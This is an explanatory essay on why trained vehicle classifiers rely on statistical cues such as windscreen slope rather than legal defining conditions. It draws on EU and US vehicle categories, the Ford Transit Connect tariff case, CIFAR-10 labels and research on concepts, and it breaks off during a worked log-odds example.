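# Statistical cues and defining features in neural networks that classify vehicles

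## Rules, tendencies and trained classifiers

A vehicle classifier is a program that assigns a picture of a vehicle to one of a fixed list of classes, such as automobile, bus or goods vehicle. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values. A training procedure sets these values using pictures that people have already labelled. A network trained in this way can come to treat a feature as evidence for a class even though no definition of the class mentions it. For example, many automobiles have steeply inclined windscreens and many lorries do not, so the slope helps a program guess the class, although no one would define an automobile by it. This example is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have published an experiment that isolates windscreen slope in a trained classifier. Evidence about real networks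 has to come from experiments on other features.

A person sorting vehicles could use a list of written conditions instead of pictures. A simple list might define an automobile as a vehicle with four or more wheels, built to carry passengers, with at most nine seats. Actual legal definitions are longer and set different boundaries. Anyone who has the list and can inspect a vehicle can check whether it meets the conditions. The network has no such list, only a large set of labeled pictures.

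### Conditions and cues

A condition is necessary for belonging to a class if every member meets it, and sufficient if everything that meets it is a member. Swartz (1997), in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, gives air as a necessary condition of human life. Air is not a sufficient condition, since a room can be full of air and have nobody in it. Sometimes a single condition is both necessary and sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) gives the example of Cockneys, traditionally defined as all and only the people born within the sound of Bow Bells.

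Most definitions need several conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes the usual pattern, in which each condition is necessary and the whole set is sufficient. The vehicle list has this form. A vehicle that meets every condition on the list is an automobile, but having four wheels is not enough, because lorries have four wheels too. A set of conditions like this is a rule, and each condition in it is a defining condition.

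A windscreen's slope is the angle between the glass and the horizontal, so a smaller angle means a more inclined windscreen. The Ford Model T and the early Land Rovers had nearly upright windscreens, while some small vans are hatchbacks with a load floor in place of the rear seats and keep the hatchback's sloping windscreen. A sloping windscreen is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being an automobile. Still, someone who can see only the front of a vehicle and notices that the glass lies well back has reason to raise their estimate that it is an automobile. A cue is an observable feature that changes the probability of a class in this way, and a tendency is the statistical link between the cue and the class, with exceptions in both directions.

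The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the contrast with the sentence "If Lambert was present, it was a good seminar", which could be true in two ways. Lambert may be a lively and insightful contributor, in which case his presence is the reason why the seminar was good. Or he may sit in silence but have a knack for picking good seminars, in which case his presence is only a reason for thinking that it was good. Similarly, being built to carry passengers is part of the reason why a vehicle counts as an automobile, while sloping glass is only a reason for thinking that it is one.

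A condition is a defining one only if somebody's stated definition requires it, so a cue can have no exceptions and still not be a defining condition. Suppose that in a collection of pictures every automobile happens to have a sloping windscreen and no goods vehicle does. Within that collection, "if it is an automobile, its windscreen slopes" is true without exception, and so is the converse. The textbook account reads a necessary condition off any true if-then sentence, so it would make the slope both necessary and sufficient there. This is a well-known problem with the account. As the encyclopedia notes, it makes the gaseous nature of the sun a necessary condition of elephants having four legs, since both happen to be true. Counting pictures cannot establish that a definition requires the slope, even if every picture fits the pattern.

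### Why hand-written rules did badly on pictures

Classifiers are trained, even though the rule for automobiles is short, because the rule describes vehicles and the program receives numbers. Stanford CS231n's lecture slides *Image Classification* (2025) give the example of a colour picture 800 pixels wide and 600 high. The computer stores it as a grid of whole numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel, or 1.44 million in all. To apply "four or more wheels", the program would first need a rule for recognising a wheel from these numbers. That rule would have to work for many kinds of wheel, and when the camera moves (which alters every pixel), the light changes or a parked bicycle is in front of the axle. Even then, the program could count only two wheels in a side view.

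Programmers tried template matching, a popular method that compares a stored pattern with the picture point by point. A UNC lecture quotes Nevatia and Binford, who in 1977 judged the method inadequate for three-dimensional scenes because objects hide one another, have moving parts and look different from different angles. In a review, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) use dogs to illustrate the difficulty. Two pictures of Samoyeds in different poses and settings may have very little in common at the level of pixels, while pictures of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds may be nearly identical. Vehicles pose the same problem. The pixel values in a front view of a hatchback differ far more from those in a side view of the same car than from those in a front view of the van version parked in the same spot.

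For a long time, engineers compromised by designing features such as edges, corners and textures by hand and letting a simple learning procedure weigh them. This took a lot of skill. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, an account of a network that steers a car, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) write that decades of handcrafted features brought "only limited success" in recognising objects. They attribute this to people's inability to put their own perceptual rules into words. For example, a driver can recognise a van but would struggle to write down how. They build learned systems themselves, so one might discount their verdict slightly, but it is not controversial.

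The move to learned features made classifiers harder to interpret. A person can read a hand-written rule and see why it produced its answer, but Bojarski and colleagues concede that it is usually impossible to understand fully how a large network produced its output.

### How training works

An image network is a stack of layers, the first of which takes in the pixel values. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer below, applies a simple non-linear function (the most popular one replaces negative values with zero) and passes the result, called its activation, to the layer above. According to LeCun and colleagues, units in the first layer typically respond to edges at particular places and angles, units in the second to arrangements of edges, and later ones to combinations that correspond to parts of familiar objects. Engineers do not specify these features.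 In a vehicle classifier, an intermediate unit might well respond to a slanting line that meets a roof, if that helped with the task.

At the top of the stack the network produces one score for each class. The scores can be any numbers, so a formula called the softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p(class k) = exp(score k) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

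The training procedure then needs a measure of how bad the answer was, called the loss. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled class:

loss = −log p(labelled class)

In an example from Stanford's CS231n course, a network classifies a picture of a cat using three possible classes. It gives cat a score of 3.2 and the two wrong classes 5.1 and −1.7. Exponentiating the scores gives 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and nearly zero. The loss is −log 0.13, or 2.04, which is worse than the loss of log 3, about 1.10, from giving all three classes equal scores. If the network had put nearly all the probability on cat, the loss would be close to zero.

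Training reduces the average loss over all the labelled pictures. For each adjustable weight (there may be hundreds of millions), the procedure calculates how a tiny increase would change the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with a few pictures at a time until the average loss stops falling. The developers then measure accuracy on a separate test set of pictures that were not used in training.

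The loss is computed from the scores and the label, with no term for wheels, seats or purpose. Suppose a network with only two classes gives a picture of an automobile a score of 2 for automobile and 1 for goods vehicle. The probability of automobile is then 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If a change in the weights raises the automobile score to 3, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss falls by the same amount whether the extra point comes from a row of seats visible through the side windows or from the angle of the glass.

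The people who labelled the pictures may have used a definition, perhaps even checking the number of seats in the registration papers, but the training procedure receives only the resulting label. Some of the definition still reaches the network indirectly, through the labelled examples. If the collection contains many upright passenger cars and many vans with sloping glass, a network that relies heavily on the slope will misclassify those pictures, which raises its loss. If there are few such pictures, relying on the slope adds almost nothing to the loss. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the general pattern, in which this type of training picks up any feature that separates the classes well enough in the data at hand. It describes a network that recognises objects by their texture as tending to "equate it with the definition of the object", although the network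 has no such definition.

### How a tendency differs from a rule

A rule gives a yes or a no. If a two-seat roadster and a nine-seat people carrier both meet the definition of an automobile, neither is more of an automobile than the other. Tendencies come in degrees, so a classifier that relies on them also gives a graded output, perhaps 0.97 for the roadster and 0.61 for the people carrier. Psychologists have argued over a similar pair of ideas about human concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes the classical theory, in which a person checks that every part of a definition applies, and prototype theory, in which only a sufficient number of typical properties must apply. Prototype theory explains why people consider apples more typical fruit than plums and classify apples as fruit more quickly.

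A classifier gives each class a probability, but most software displays only the most probable class, so the output is easy to mistake for the result of a rule. Two vehicles can both be labelled "automobile" even though slightly different glass would have changed one of the labels to "goods vehicle". A probability of 0.61 expresses how strongly the picture supports the label, given the pictures used in training. It does not mean that the vehicle is 61 per cent automobile, because under the written rule a vehicle either is an automobile or is not.

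A vehicle that fails a defining condition also cannot make up for it with other features. A rule that demands four wheels excludes the Reliant Robin, a small British family car with three, regardless of its doors, seats and luggage space. A statistical cue cannot rule out a category by itself. In the simplest classifier that LeCun and colleagues describe, the program adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, so if an upright windscreen takes one point off the automobile total and rear passenger windows add three, the total still rises by two. Deep networks are more complicated, because the effect of one feature can depend on the others, but their final scores still come from sums in which strong evidence can outweigh weak evidence.

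A neural network can implement a strict definition exactly. Suppose a single unit has three inputs, each of them 1 if a defining condition holds and 0 if it fails. If all the weights are 1 and the threshold is 2.5, only a vehicle that meets all three conditions exceeds the threshold. The difficulty is getting those inputs from a picture. The number of seats may not be visible from the camera's position, and the network has to infer the purpose for which the vehicle was built from whatever visible traces that purpose has left.

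A rule holds in any fleet, while the reliability of a tendency depends on the population sampled. People may well argue over whether a double-cab pickup is built to carry passengers, but shipping it to another country does not change the answer. In a car park full of hatchbacks and box lorries, a sloping windscreen is nearly enough to identify a passenger vehicle. It is close to worthless at the depot of a courier firm whose vans are derived from hatchbacks and have the same windscreen.

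An episode in the PilotNet work suggests how abruptly this can matter, but the task there was to keep a car in its lane, not to classify anything. Bojarski and colleagues prepared a trade show demonstration on a closed course in Las Vegas, using training data recorded there during an unusually rainy spell. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lanes after the fencing and banners around the track changed, even though the network and the task were the same. The team quickly retrained the network on site with recordings that included different light and different objects at the edge of the track, and the car drove well throughout the show. They do not report which features the network had relied on before, so we can't conclude that it steered by the banners. But something that had accompanied correct steering in the original recordings evidently no longer did.

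## What makes a vehicle an automobile in law, in datasets and in everyday judgement

Deciding whether a classifier has put a vehicle in the wrong class requires a definition of the classes, and "automobile" has many definitions. Regulators wrote theirs to decide which safety tests a vehicle must pass, how much import duty its owner owes or how much fuel it may burn. The people who assemble image datasets wrote others. All of these definitions include a family saloon and exclude an articulated lorry, but they differ on vans, pickups, off-roaders and some hatchbacks.

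### Cars and vans in Europe

The European Union bases its vehicle categories on a scheme from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UNECE's *Consolidated Resolution on the Construction of Vehicles (R.E.3)* (2023) puts vehicles with at least four wheels in category M if they are used to carry passengers and in category N if they are used to carry goods. M1 covers passenger vehicles with at most eight seats besides the driver's, and N1 covers goods vehicles with a maximum mass of up to 3,500 kg. An ordinary car is in M1, and a small van is normally in N1. The three-condition example rule given earlier is roughly M1 in plain words.

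EU law refers to a vehicle's design rather than its use. Article 4 ("Vehicle categories") of *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) puts a motor vehicle in category M if its manufacturer designed and built it "primarily" to carry passengers and their luggage. M1 keeps the limit of eight passenger seats and adds that there must be no space for standing passengers. Under this wording, a hatchback stays in M1 even if a plumber fills it with pipes, whereas the UN wording leaves some room for argument. The regulation also restricts the term "motor vehicle" to power-driven vehicles with at least four wheels and a design speed above 25 km/h.

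"Primarily" is difficult to check on a vehicle that carries five people and half a tonne of tools. An earlier act, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 678/2011* (2011), had already concluded that the EU needed new criteria for separating M from N. The current ones are in Annex I of *Regulation (EU) 2018/858*, which Britain kept in its own law after leaving the EU. For a van whose driver and load share a single body, the main criteria for N1 are:

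- at most six seats besides the driver's
- a capacity for goods, in kilograms, at least equal to the capacity for people
- a door designed for loading, which at the rear must give an opening at least 600 mm high (or 800 mm high and 1.28 square metres in area if there is a second row of seats)
- a generally flat load floor, at least 40 per cent as long as the wheelbase (30 per cent with a second row)
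- either a complete separation between the seats and the load, or devices that hold the load in place when the driver brakes

A vehicle must meet all of the criteria to count as a van. If it fails one, it goes into M1, the legal class of passenger cars, so that class includes some vehicles only because they did not qualify as vans.

The capacity test is simple arithmetic. For a vehicle with more than two passenger seats, the condition is

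P − (M + 68N) ≥ 68N

where P is the maximum permitted mass when loaded, M is the mass of the vehicle ready to drive, N is the number of seats besides the driver's, and 68 kg is the allowance for each passenger. Suppose a five-seat van has a P of 2,000 kg and an M of 1,450 kg. Its four passengers account for 272 kg, which leaves 278 kg for goods, and 278 is more than 272, so the van passes. If the manufacturer adds 10 kg of soundproofing, only 268 kg is left and the van becomes a passenger car. It looks exactly the same from the street.

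UNECE has a similar test for multi-purpose vehicles, but there the left side must be strictly greater than the right. A van with exactly 272 kg to spare would therefore pass the EU's test and fail the UN's. This difference has probably never mattered in practice, but it shows that definitions can vary slightly even between two closely related documents.

The legal definition also changes over time. The UN definition of M1 counts seats other than the driver's, which is awkward for a vehicle with no driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend the Consolidated Resolution on the Construction of Vehicles* (2025) describes a plan to extend the resolution to vehicles with automated driving systems and to add two subcategories, X and Y.

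### Automobiles in American law

In the United States, fuel-economy regulations give the word "automobile" a wider meaning. *§ 523.3 Automobile* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, covers any four-wheeled vehicle that runs on fuel, is rated at less than 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kg) and was made mainly for use on public roads. Most pickups and cargo vans are therefore automobiles. The regulations divide automobiles into passenger and non-passenger types, which correspond roughly to M1 and N1.

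According to eCFR's *§ 523.4 Passenger automobile* (2024), a passenger automobile is one manufactured primarily to transport at most ten people, unless it is capable of off-highway operation. Under eCFR's *§ 523.5 Non-passenger automobile*, a vehicle falls outside the passenger class if it performs any one of several functions, such as carrying property on an open bed, providing temporary living quarters, or offering more room for cargo than for passengers. In Europe, by contrast, a van counts as a goods vehicle only if it meets every criterion on the European list.

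A vehicle can also leave the passenger class if it is suited to off-road driving. It must have four-wheel drive or a weight rating above 6,000 pounds, and it must meet at least four of five minimum measurements, such as a ground clearance of 20 cm. None of the five is necessary on its own, but the test is still a strict rule because an inspector only counts the measurements a vehicle meets and never weighs one against another.

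The UNECE and American schemes classify some common vehicles differently. A car well equipped for off-road use remains an M1 vehicle under the UNECE scheme, with the letter G added to its category, but can be a non-passenger automobile in America. A motor caravan is a special kind of M1 vehicle, but its beds make it a non-passenger automobile under the American scheme. A ten-seat minibus has one seat too many for M1, but can be a passenger automobile in America if the driver counts as one of the ten people.

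### Where the windscreen appears

None of the criteria above mentions the windscreen. American safety regulations come closest, in their definition of "forward control", an arrangement in which the driver sits far forward, as in many delivery vans. In the copy from J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, a vehicle has forward control if more than half the engine's length is behind the foremost point of the windscreen's base and the steering wheel's hub is in the front quarter of the vehicle. A draft EU approval form from the European Commission (2016) also has a line for whether the driving cab is "forward control or bonneted".

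The American definition depends on where the base of the windshield is. Two vans with the windshield base, engine and steering wheel in the same positions would either both meet the definition or both fail it, even if one windshield were upright and the other inclined at 40 degrees. Because the definition describes a layout, it does not by itself make a vehicle a passenger car or a goods vehicle.

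One of the five off-road measurements regulators use is the approach angle, which limits how steep a ramp the vehicle can drive onto without scraping its nose. The American minimum is 28 degrees. Regulators could have specified the slope of the windscreen just as easily if they had wanted it to count.

### The Transit Connect's disposable seats

Written criteria do not always end disputes. In December 2011 Ford imported a shipment of Transit Connect vans through Baltimore from its factory in Turkey. The US Court of International Trade explained that customers had ordered cargo vans, but Ford imported them with a second row of seats. After the vans cleared customs, but before they left the port, workers removed the seats and covered the rear footwell with a steel panel. In some vans they also replaced the sliding-door windows with solid panels. Ford recycled or otherwise disposed of the seats.

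The reason was import duty, which is 2.5 per cent on passenger vehicles and 25 per cent on goods vehicles. (The higher rate began as a retaliatory duty and is nicknamed the "chicken tax".) On a van worth $20,000 the difference is $4,500, much more than the cost of the disposable seats. The lower rate applies to motor vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons", so the case depended on what Ford had designed the van to do.

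The trade court ruled for Ford in 2017, reasoning that the van's rear seats still counted as seats even though they were cheap. *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019), from the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, reversed that decision. A vehicle gets the lower rate only if its intended purpose of carrying people outweighs that of carrying goods, and the judges considered evidence for both. Much of the van's structure suggested that it was meant for passengers. It shared its chassis and drivetrain with the Ford Focus, a passenger car, and it had front-wheel drive, windows in the sliding doors and no barrier behind the front seats. But its fittings suggested that it was meant for cargo. The rear seats had no headrests, and Ford had removed some of the wires that support a passenger's back. There were no vents, speakers or side airbags behind the front row, and the cargo floor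 was bare painted metal.

Ford's reasons for making these choices seem to have counted most. Ford built each van to order, so it knew that nobody would ever use those rear seats, and the opinion calls them a sham. The sixth digit of the vehicle identification number showed which vans were due to lose their seats. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2020, according to *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* (2020), a page on the litigation from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that had supported Ford.

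Two courts put the same vans in different classes, although the parties did not dispute the material facts. The tariff heading has a defining condition, but the judges could not measure it directly, so they inferred it from cues, much as a classifier does. The cues were windows, carpets and vents, none of which is part of the definition. A passenger car can have a bare floor, and a cargo van can have coat hooks.

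However, they could also ask why a cue was present and disregard it if the reason was bad. A photograph of the van on the dock would have shown rear seats and side windows, but one taken a few days later might have shown neither. A network that relied on those features could easily have changed its answer between the two photographs, although Ford's design was the same throughout.

Other parts of the law would have treated the van differently. Customs officers look at a vehicle in its condition as imported, while the fuel-economy regulations compare cargo and passenger space in the vehicle "as sold to the first retail purchaser", and the seats had been removed by then. Legal schemes also treat borderline vehicles in opposite ways. In a brief in the Ford case, the US government cited a 1994 decision to argue that a vehicle equally capable of carrying people and goods belongs under the goods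 heading. In the EU, a vehicle that does not fully qualify as a goods vehicle is a passenger car.

### The PT Cruiser as a light truck

Chrysler's PT Cruiser was a tall five-seat hatchback with styling borrowed from the 1930s. Most people would have called it a car, and in the UN scheme a hatchback is a type of M1 bodywork. American fuel economy regulations classified it as a light truck, which they then called a "non-passenger automobile".

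Under the older wording of *§ 523.5 Light truck*, a vehicle qualified as a light truck if its owner could remove the seats with simple tools, leaving a flat floor from the front of the removed seats to the back of the interior. The regulation names no models, but the PT Cruiser evidently qualified because Chrysler made its rear seat removable. Carmakers have to meet separate average fuel-economy targets for cars and light trucks, so classifying a fairly economical hatchback as a truck helped Chrysler more by raising its truck average.

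This route closed with model year 2012. Vehicles can still qualify as light trucks through seats that fold or come out, but only if they have at least three rows as standard. NHTSA's *TP-523 Vehicle Classification* (2024), a test procedure from the American road safety regulator, describes the 2009 amendment as clearly distinguishing light trucks from passenger cars. The PT Cruiser had two rows and front-wheel drive, and Chrysler stopped making it in 2010. An identical car built two years later would have been a passenger automobile, and a classifier could not determine from a photograph which version of the regulation applied.

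### What the labels mean in CIFAR-10

The labels in an image dataset may follow none of these definitions. CIFAR-10, which researchers have used for years to test image classifiers, contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, divided equally among ten classes. The classes include "automobile" and "truck" along with animals, aeroplanes and ships.

Krizhevsky (2009), in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, describes how he and his colleagues paid students to label pictures originally collected from web searches. A picture belonged in a class if the class name was a likely answer to the question "What is in this picture?" The object could be partly hidden or at an odd angle, as long as the student could still identify it. The students did not check registration documents, and the images, at 32 by 32 pixels, were too small for anyone to count a vehicle's seats.

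According to the collection's website, "automobile" includes saloons, SUVs and similar vehicles, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickups. Excluding pickups is a sensible way to keep the classes apart, but it removes vehicles that fall between cars and big trucks, where most of the difficulties with the legal definitions arise. The convention also differs from American fuel economy regulations, which classify many SUVs as non-passenger automobiles.

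The "automobile" class that a network learns from CIFAR-10 is therefore narrower and vaguer than its name. The network learns to separate things that students readily called automobiles from big trucks and eight other kinds of object. If a user shows it a pickup, the softmax must still divide a total probability of one among the ten classes, and "automobile" may well get most of it. CIFAR-10 excludes pickups, so its labelling convention can't settle whether that answer is right. Test accuracy can't settle it either, because the test pictures follow the same convention. A network could score very highly on CIFAR-10 and still be useless for telling an M1 vehicle from an N1 van.

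### Defining and characteristic features

The students were relying on everyday judgement, which psychologists have studied. In *Structure and Process in Semantic Memory*, Smith, Shoben and Rips (1974) proposed that people decide whether a sentence such as "a robin is a bird" is true by using two kinds of feature stored with each word. Defining features are essential to the meaning, such as having wings for a robin, while characteristic features are only usual, such as perching in trees. They treated the difference as one of degree, with a cut-off somewhere along the scale.

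Their model has two stages. A person first compares all the features of the two words, defining and characteristic, and gets an overall impression of similarity. The person quickly answers "true" if the similarity is very high or "false" if it is very low. If it falls in between, the person goes on to a second, slower stage, which compares only the defining features. This explains why people confirm that a robin is a bird faster than that a chicken is one. It also explains why they are slow to reject "a bat is a bird", since bats resemble birds in many ways but lack some of the defining features.

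For vehicles, a sloping windscreen would be a characteristic feature, so the model would predict a quick "yes" for a low saloon and a slower one for a boxy off-roader with upright glass. A trained classifier resembles the first stage alone, because it does not go on to check the defining conditions when the evidence is mixed. The comparison is loose, because Smith and colleagues were describing features stored in a person's memory, while a defining condition in a regulation is written down, whether or not anyone remembers it.

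Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, doubted that everyday categories need defining features. They chose six categories, including vehicles, furniture and fruit, and took 20 items from each. Each of 400 students listed the attributes of six items, one from each category, with a minute and a half per item, so every item received 20 lists. Rosch and Mervis then gave each attribute a weight equal to the number of items in the category that had it. For example, if 14 of the 20 vehicles had wheels, having wheels would have a weight of 14. An item's family resemblance score was the sum of the weights of its attributes.

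They compared these scores with ratings of how typical each item was of its category. The correlation was 0.92 for vehicles and ranged from 0.84 to 0.94 across the six categories. Cars were the most typical vehicles and lifts the least. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, but the five least typical had only two. So people find an item typical when it shares many attributes with the rest of its category, and the least typical items may share very little with one another.

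This correlation does not establish which way the influence runs. Rosch and Mervis therefore also invented categories of letter strings, so that they could control the overlap, and people again found the strings with more overlap easier to learn and more typical. These results concern what makes something a good example of a vehicle, a much broader category than automobiles, and do not show whether windscreens in particular matter.

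A category can have a definition even if people rate some of its members as better examples than others. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) showed this in *What Some Concepts Might Not Be*. They asked people to rate examples of everyday categories, again including vehicles, and of categories that clearly have definitions, such as even numbers. On a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), people gave the number 4 an average of 1.1 and the number 106 an average of 3.9. They also confirmed the membership of good examples faster than that of poor ones. When asked directly whether some numbers could be more even than others, people said no, but then gave graded ratings anyway.

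Every even number is divisible by two, so the typicality ratings cannot have measured degrees of membership. They presumably reflected something like familiarity or how quickly an example comes to mind. Likewise, people may find a saloon more typical than a nine-seat people carrier even though both are fully in M1. Graded judgements about a category are therefore no evidence against a sharp legal definition of it. We also can't infer from the legal definition that people use it when they look at a vehicle.

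### Which conditions a photograph can show

The EU classes M1 and N1 are probably the most convenient pair for checking a classifier that separates cars from small vans. Their criteria mostly require counting and measuring, and they specify how to classify a vehicle that fails one. A classifier used to set American import duties needs the American definitions instead. Much of either definition can't be checked from an ordinary picture.

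| Condition | Where it matters | What an outside photograph can show |
|---|---|---|
| Four wheels | Europe and US | Usually enough to infer it |
| Open load bed | US | Yes, from most angles |
| Approach angle and ground clearance | US off-road test | A rough estimate, from a level side view |
| Number of seats | Europe and US | Some of them, through clear glass |
| Length of the load floor | EU test for N1 | A rough estimate, if there are rear side windows |
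| Size of the rear opening | EU test for N1 | Only with the doors open |
| Permitted mass and mass ready to drive | EU test for N1 | No |
| Main purpose of the design | Europe and US | Only indirect signs, such as rear windows |
| Model year | US seat-removal test | Not if the model stayed the same |

Under the EU's Annex I, a removable seat counts towards the total whenever its anchors are present, even if the seat has been taken out. UNECE similarly counts a seating position wherever there are usable anchorages, and a manufacturer who wants an anchorage not to count has to obstruct it physically, for instance by welding a plate over it. An empty load area can therefore legally count as having three seats, and a photograph taken straight through the open back door might not show this.

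Mass is even harder to judge from a picture, because two vans can look identical and differ only in the figures on their paperwork. The Transit Connect vans in the Ford case were rated at 5,005 pounds, against 4,965 for the passenger version. The appeal judges considered this 40-pound difference, among other points, but gave it little importance. When two vehicles in different classes look the same in a picture, a program that uses only the picture must give them the same answer, however much it is trained, and so it gets at least one of them wrong.

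The purpose of the design is easier to guess, because vehicles designed for passengers tend to have rear windows and often have a low roof and a sloping windscreen. A network trained on M1 and N1 labels will therefore often be right.

People who label vans from photographs cannot see the payload any more than the network can, and will probably rely on the windows and the general shape. If they also label the test pictures, a network that has learned their habits will look more accurate than it is. A test of whether a classifier follows the M1 definition therefore needs labels from each vehicle's approval certificate or registration record.

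## How much a sloping windscreen tells about the class

After settling on a definition, the person checking a classifier has to measure how closely windscreen slope correlates with the class, because the danger of relying on slope depends on that correlation.

### Why car windscreens slope

Windscreens slope mainly to reduce drag on the vehicle, because air flows more easily over inclined glass than over an upright pane. Jalopnik's motoring article *Why Most Cars Have Slanted Windshields, But Trucks Keep Theirs Straight* dates the spread of wind-tunnel testing to the late 1920s and early 1930s. Lorries would benefit from lower drag too, but their makers tend to reduce it in other ways, such as curved cab roofs and skirts along the trailer.

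According to Jalopnik, lorries keep upright windscreens because inclined glass distorts the driver's view more, as does larger glass. An ordinary car's windscreen measures about 80 cm by 150 cm, while a large motorhome's can be 180 cm by 264 cm, roughly four times the area. The article cites no studies for this, but engineers have documented other optical drawbacks of inclined glass, which carmakers evidently accept. *Veiling Glare* (1992) ranks the windscreen's angle first among the factors that create a haze of reflected light on the glass, ahead of the gloss of the dashboard. *The Influence of Automobile Windscreen Rake on Effective Light Transmittance* estimates that the inclination of the windscreens in Britain's ten best-selling cars of 2008 reduced the light passing through the glass to around or below the minimum that international standards set for light striking it squarely.

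The layout of the cab also limits how far a windscreen can slope. In many lorries the driver sits close to the front axle, behind a very short bonnet or none, which leaves little room for sloping glass. A windscreen that rises 90 cm takes up 156 cm from front to back at 30 degrees from the horizontal, but only 16 cm at 80 degrees.

A working group on pedestrian safety had to deal with such vehicles when it drafted crash tests based on a car with a long bonnet. UNECE's *Final Report on the Development of a Global Technical Regulation* (2007) describes vehicles with a very short bonnet and a nearly vertical front as "generally cargo vehicles", and the group recommended exempting them. The exemption would cover vehicles with less than one metre between the front axle and the driver's seat. France and Italy wanted to extend it to the category that contains ordinary passenger cars, which suggests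 that some of those have flat fronts too.

Some delegates also argued that vehicles of up to 4,500 kg usually have front ends similar to those of lighter vehicles. If they were right, the slope is a much better cue for telling cars from heavy lorries than from small vans.

Speed, size and the driver's position make the link between slope and class fairly durable, but they don't define the class. A city bus has a large upright windscreen for much the same reasons as a lorry, although it carries only passengers.

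### Measured angles

Published windscreen angles follow two conventions. The angles here are from the horizontal, but some engineers measure from the vertical and often call the angle "rake". A windscreen with a rake of 60 degrees is at 30 degrees to the horizontal.

*Impact of Vehicle Steering Strategy on the Severity of Pedestrian Head Injury* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives windscreen angles of 30 degrees for a saloon, 34 for an SUV and 46 for a multi-purpose vehicle, or people carrier. The angles appear to be measured from the horizontal, like the bonnet angles in the same list. They come from three simplified computer models for simulating collisions and are not averages for vehicles on the road. All three models represent passenger vehicles, yet their windscreen angles differ by as much as 16 degrees.

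A far larger set of measurements comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. Hu, Monfort and Cicchino (2024) measured the windscreen angle and four other front-end features for 2,958 combinations of make, series and model year in *The association between passenger-vehicle front-end profiles and pedestrian injury severity*. They marked the features by hand on side-view photographs and measured them with image-analysis software, as Hu and Cicchino (2025) explain in *Effects of driver direct visibility in passenger vehicles*.

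Hu and Cicchino found that larger windscreen angles went with smaller blind zones. On their scale, a larger angle seems to mean more upright glass, so the scale needs no conversion. For a driver of average male height, the nearest visible point on the road ahead was about 5 cm closer for each extra degree. They advise carmakers to make the pillars beside the windscreen less sloped.

The institute collected these angles to study injuries and visibility, and its vehicle types do not match the legal classes. Its "passenger vehicles" include pickups. The visibility study groups minivans with large vans, so that group's average could mix people carriers with cargo vans. The sample contains no heavy lorries or buses, for which published angles are hard to find.

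Someone checking a classifier may therefore have to measure the slopes in their own fleet, and the apparent slope also depends on the camera's position. A windscreen at 32 degrees appears at that angle from directly beside the vehicle, but at about 41 degrees if the camera moves halfway round towards the front, because the vehicle then looks shorter but no lower. A network receives only the apparent slope, so the cue is probably weaker in photographs from mixed angles than measurements of the vehicles would suggest.

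### An example with invented numbers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, automobiles have an average windscreen slope of 32 degrees and goods vehicles an average of 48. The slopes in each class follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 8 degrees, so about two-thirds of the vehicles are within 8 degrees of their class average. The fleet contains equal numbers of the two classes.

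A convenient measure of the evidence is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "automobile" to the probability of "goods vehicle". Log-odds of zero mean that the classes are equally likely, and positive values favour "automobile". In a network with two classes, the log-odds are the difference between the two scores, so the scores of 2 and 1 in the earlier training example give log-odds of 1, or a probability of 0.73 for "automobile".

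With equal numbers in each class, the odds at a slope of x degrees are the height of the automobile curve at x divided by the height of the goods vehicle curve. The height of each curve is proportional to exp(−(x − average)² / 128), where 128 is twice the square of the standard deviation. The logarithm of the ratio is then

log-odds = [(x − 48)² − (x − 32)²] / 128

= (1280 − 32x) / 128

= 10 − x/4

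Each extra degree of windscreen angle lowers the log-odds that the vehicle is an automobile by 0.25. At 32 degrees the log-odds are 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88 per cent. At 40 degrees they are 0 and the probability is 50 per cent. At 48 degrees they are −2 and the probability is 12 per cent.

A program that has only the slope and must choose one class does best with a cut at 40 degrees, classifying vehicles below it as automobiles and those above it as goods vehicles. The cut is one standard deviation from each class's average. In a normal distribution, 84 per cent of cases fall on the same side of the cut as their average, so the program is right 84 per cent of the time. In a fleet of 500 automobiles and 500 goods vehicles, it misclassifies about 79 of each.

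These mistakes are conflict cases, vehicles whose cue points to one class while the definition puts them in the other. The people carrier modelled by Wang and colleagues would be one. Its windscreen slopes at 46 degrees, which gives log-odds of −1.5, so the slope alone gives it an 82 per cent probability of being a goods vehicle.

The assumption that windscreen slope varies equally in both classes is probably the least realistic one here. Goods vehicles range from vans based on hatchbacks to flat-fronted lorries, so their slopes may well vary more. If the standard deviation for goods vehicles were 12 degrees, the best cutoff would move only slightly, to about 40.7 degrees, but it would misclassify 27 per cent of goods vehicles and only 14 per cent of automobiles. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

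### What happens when the fleet changes

Now suppose that 80 per cent of the fleet are automobiles, while the slopes within each class stay the same. Before anyone looks at a windscreen, the odds are already four to one in favour of "automobile". The logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, and adding it gives

log-odds = 11.39 − x/4

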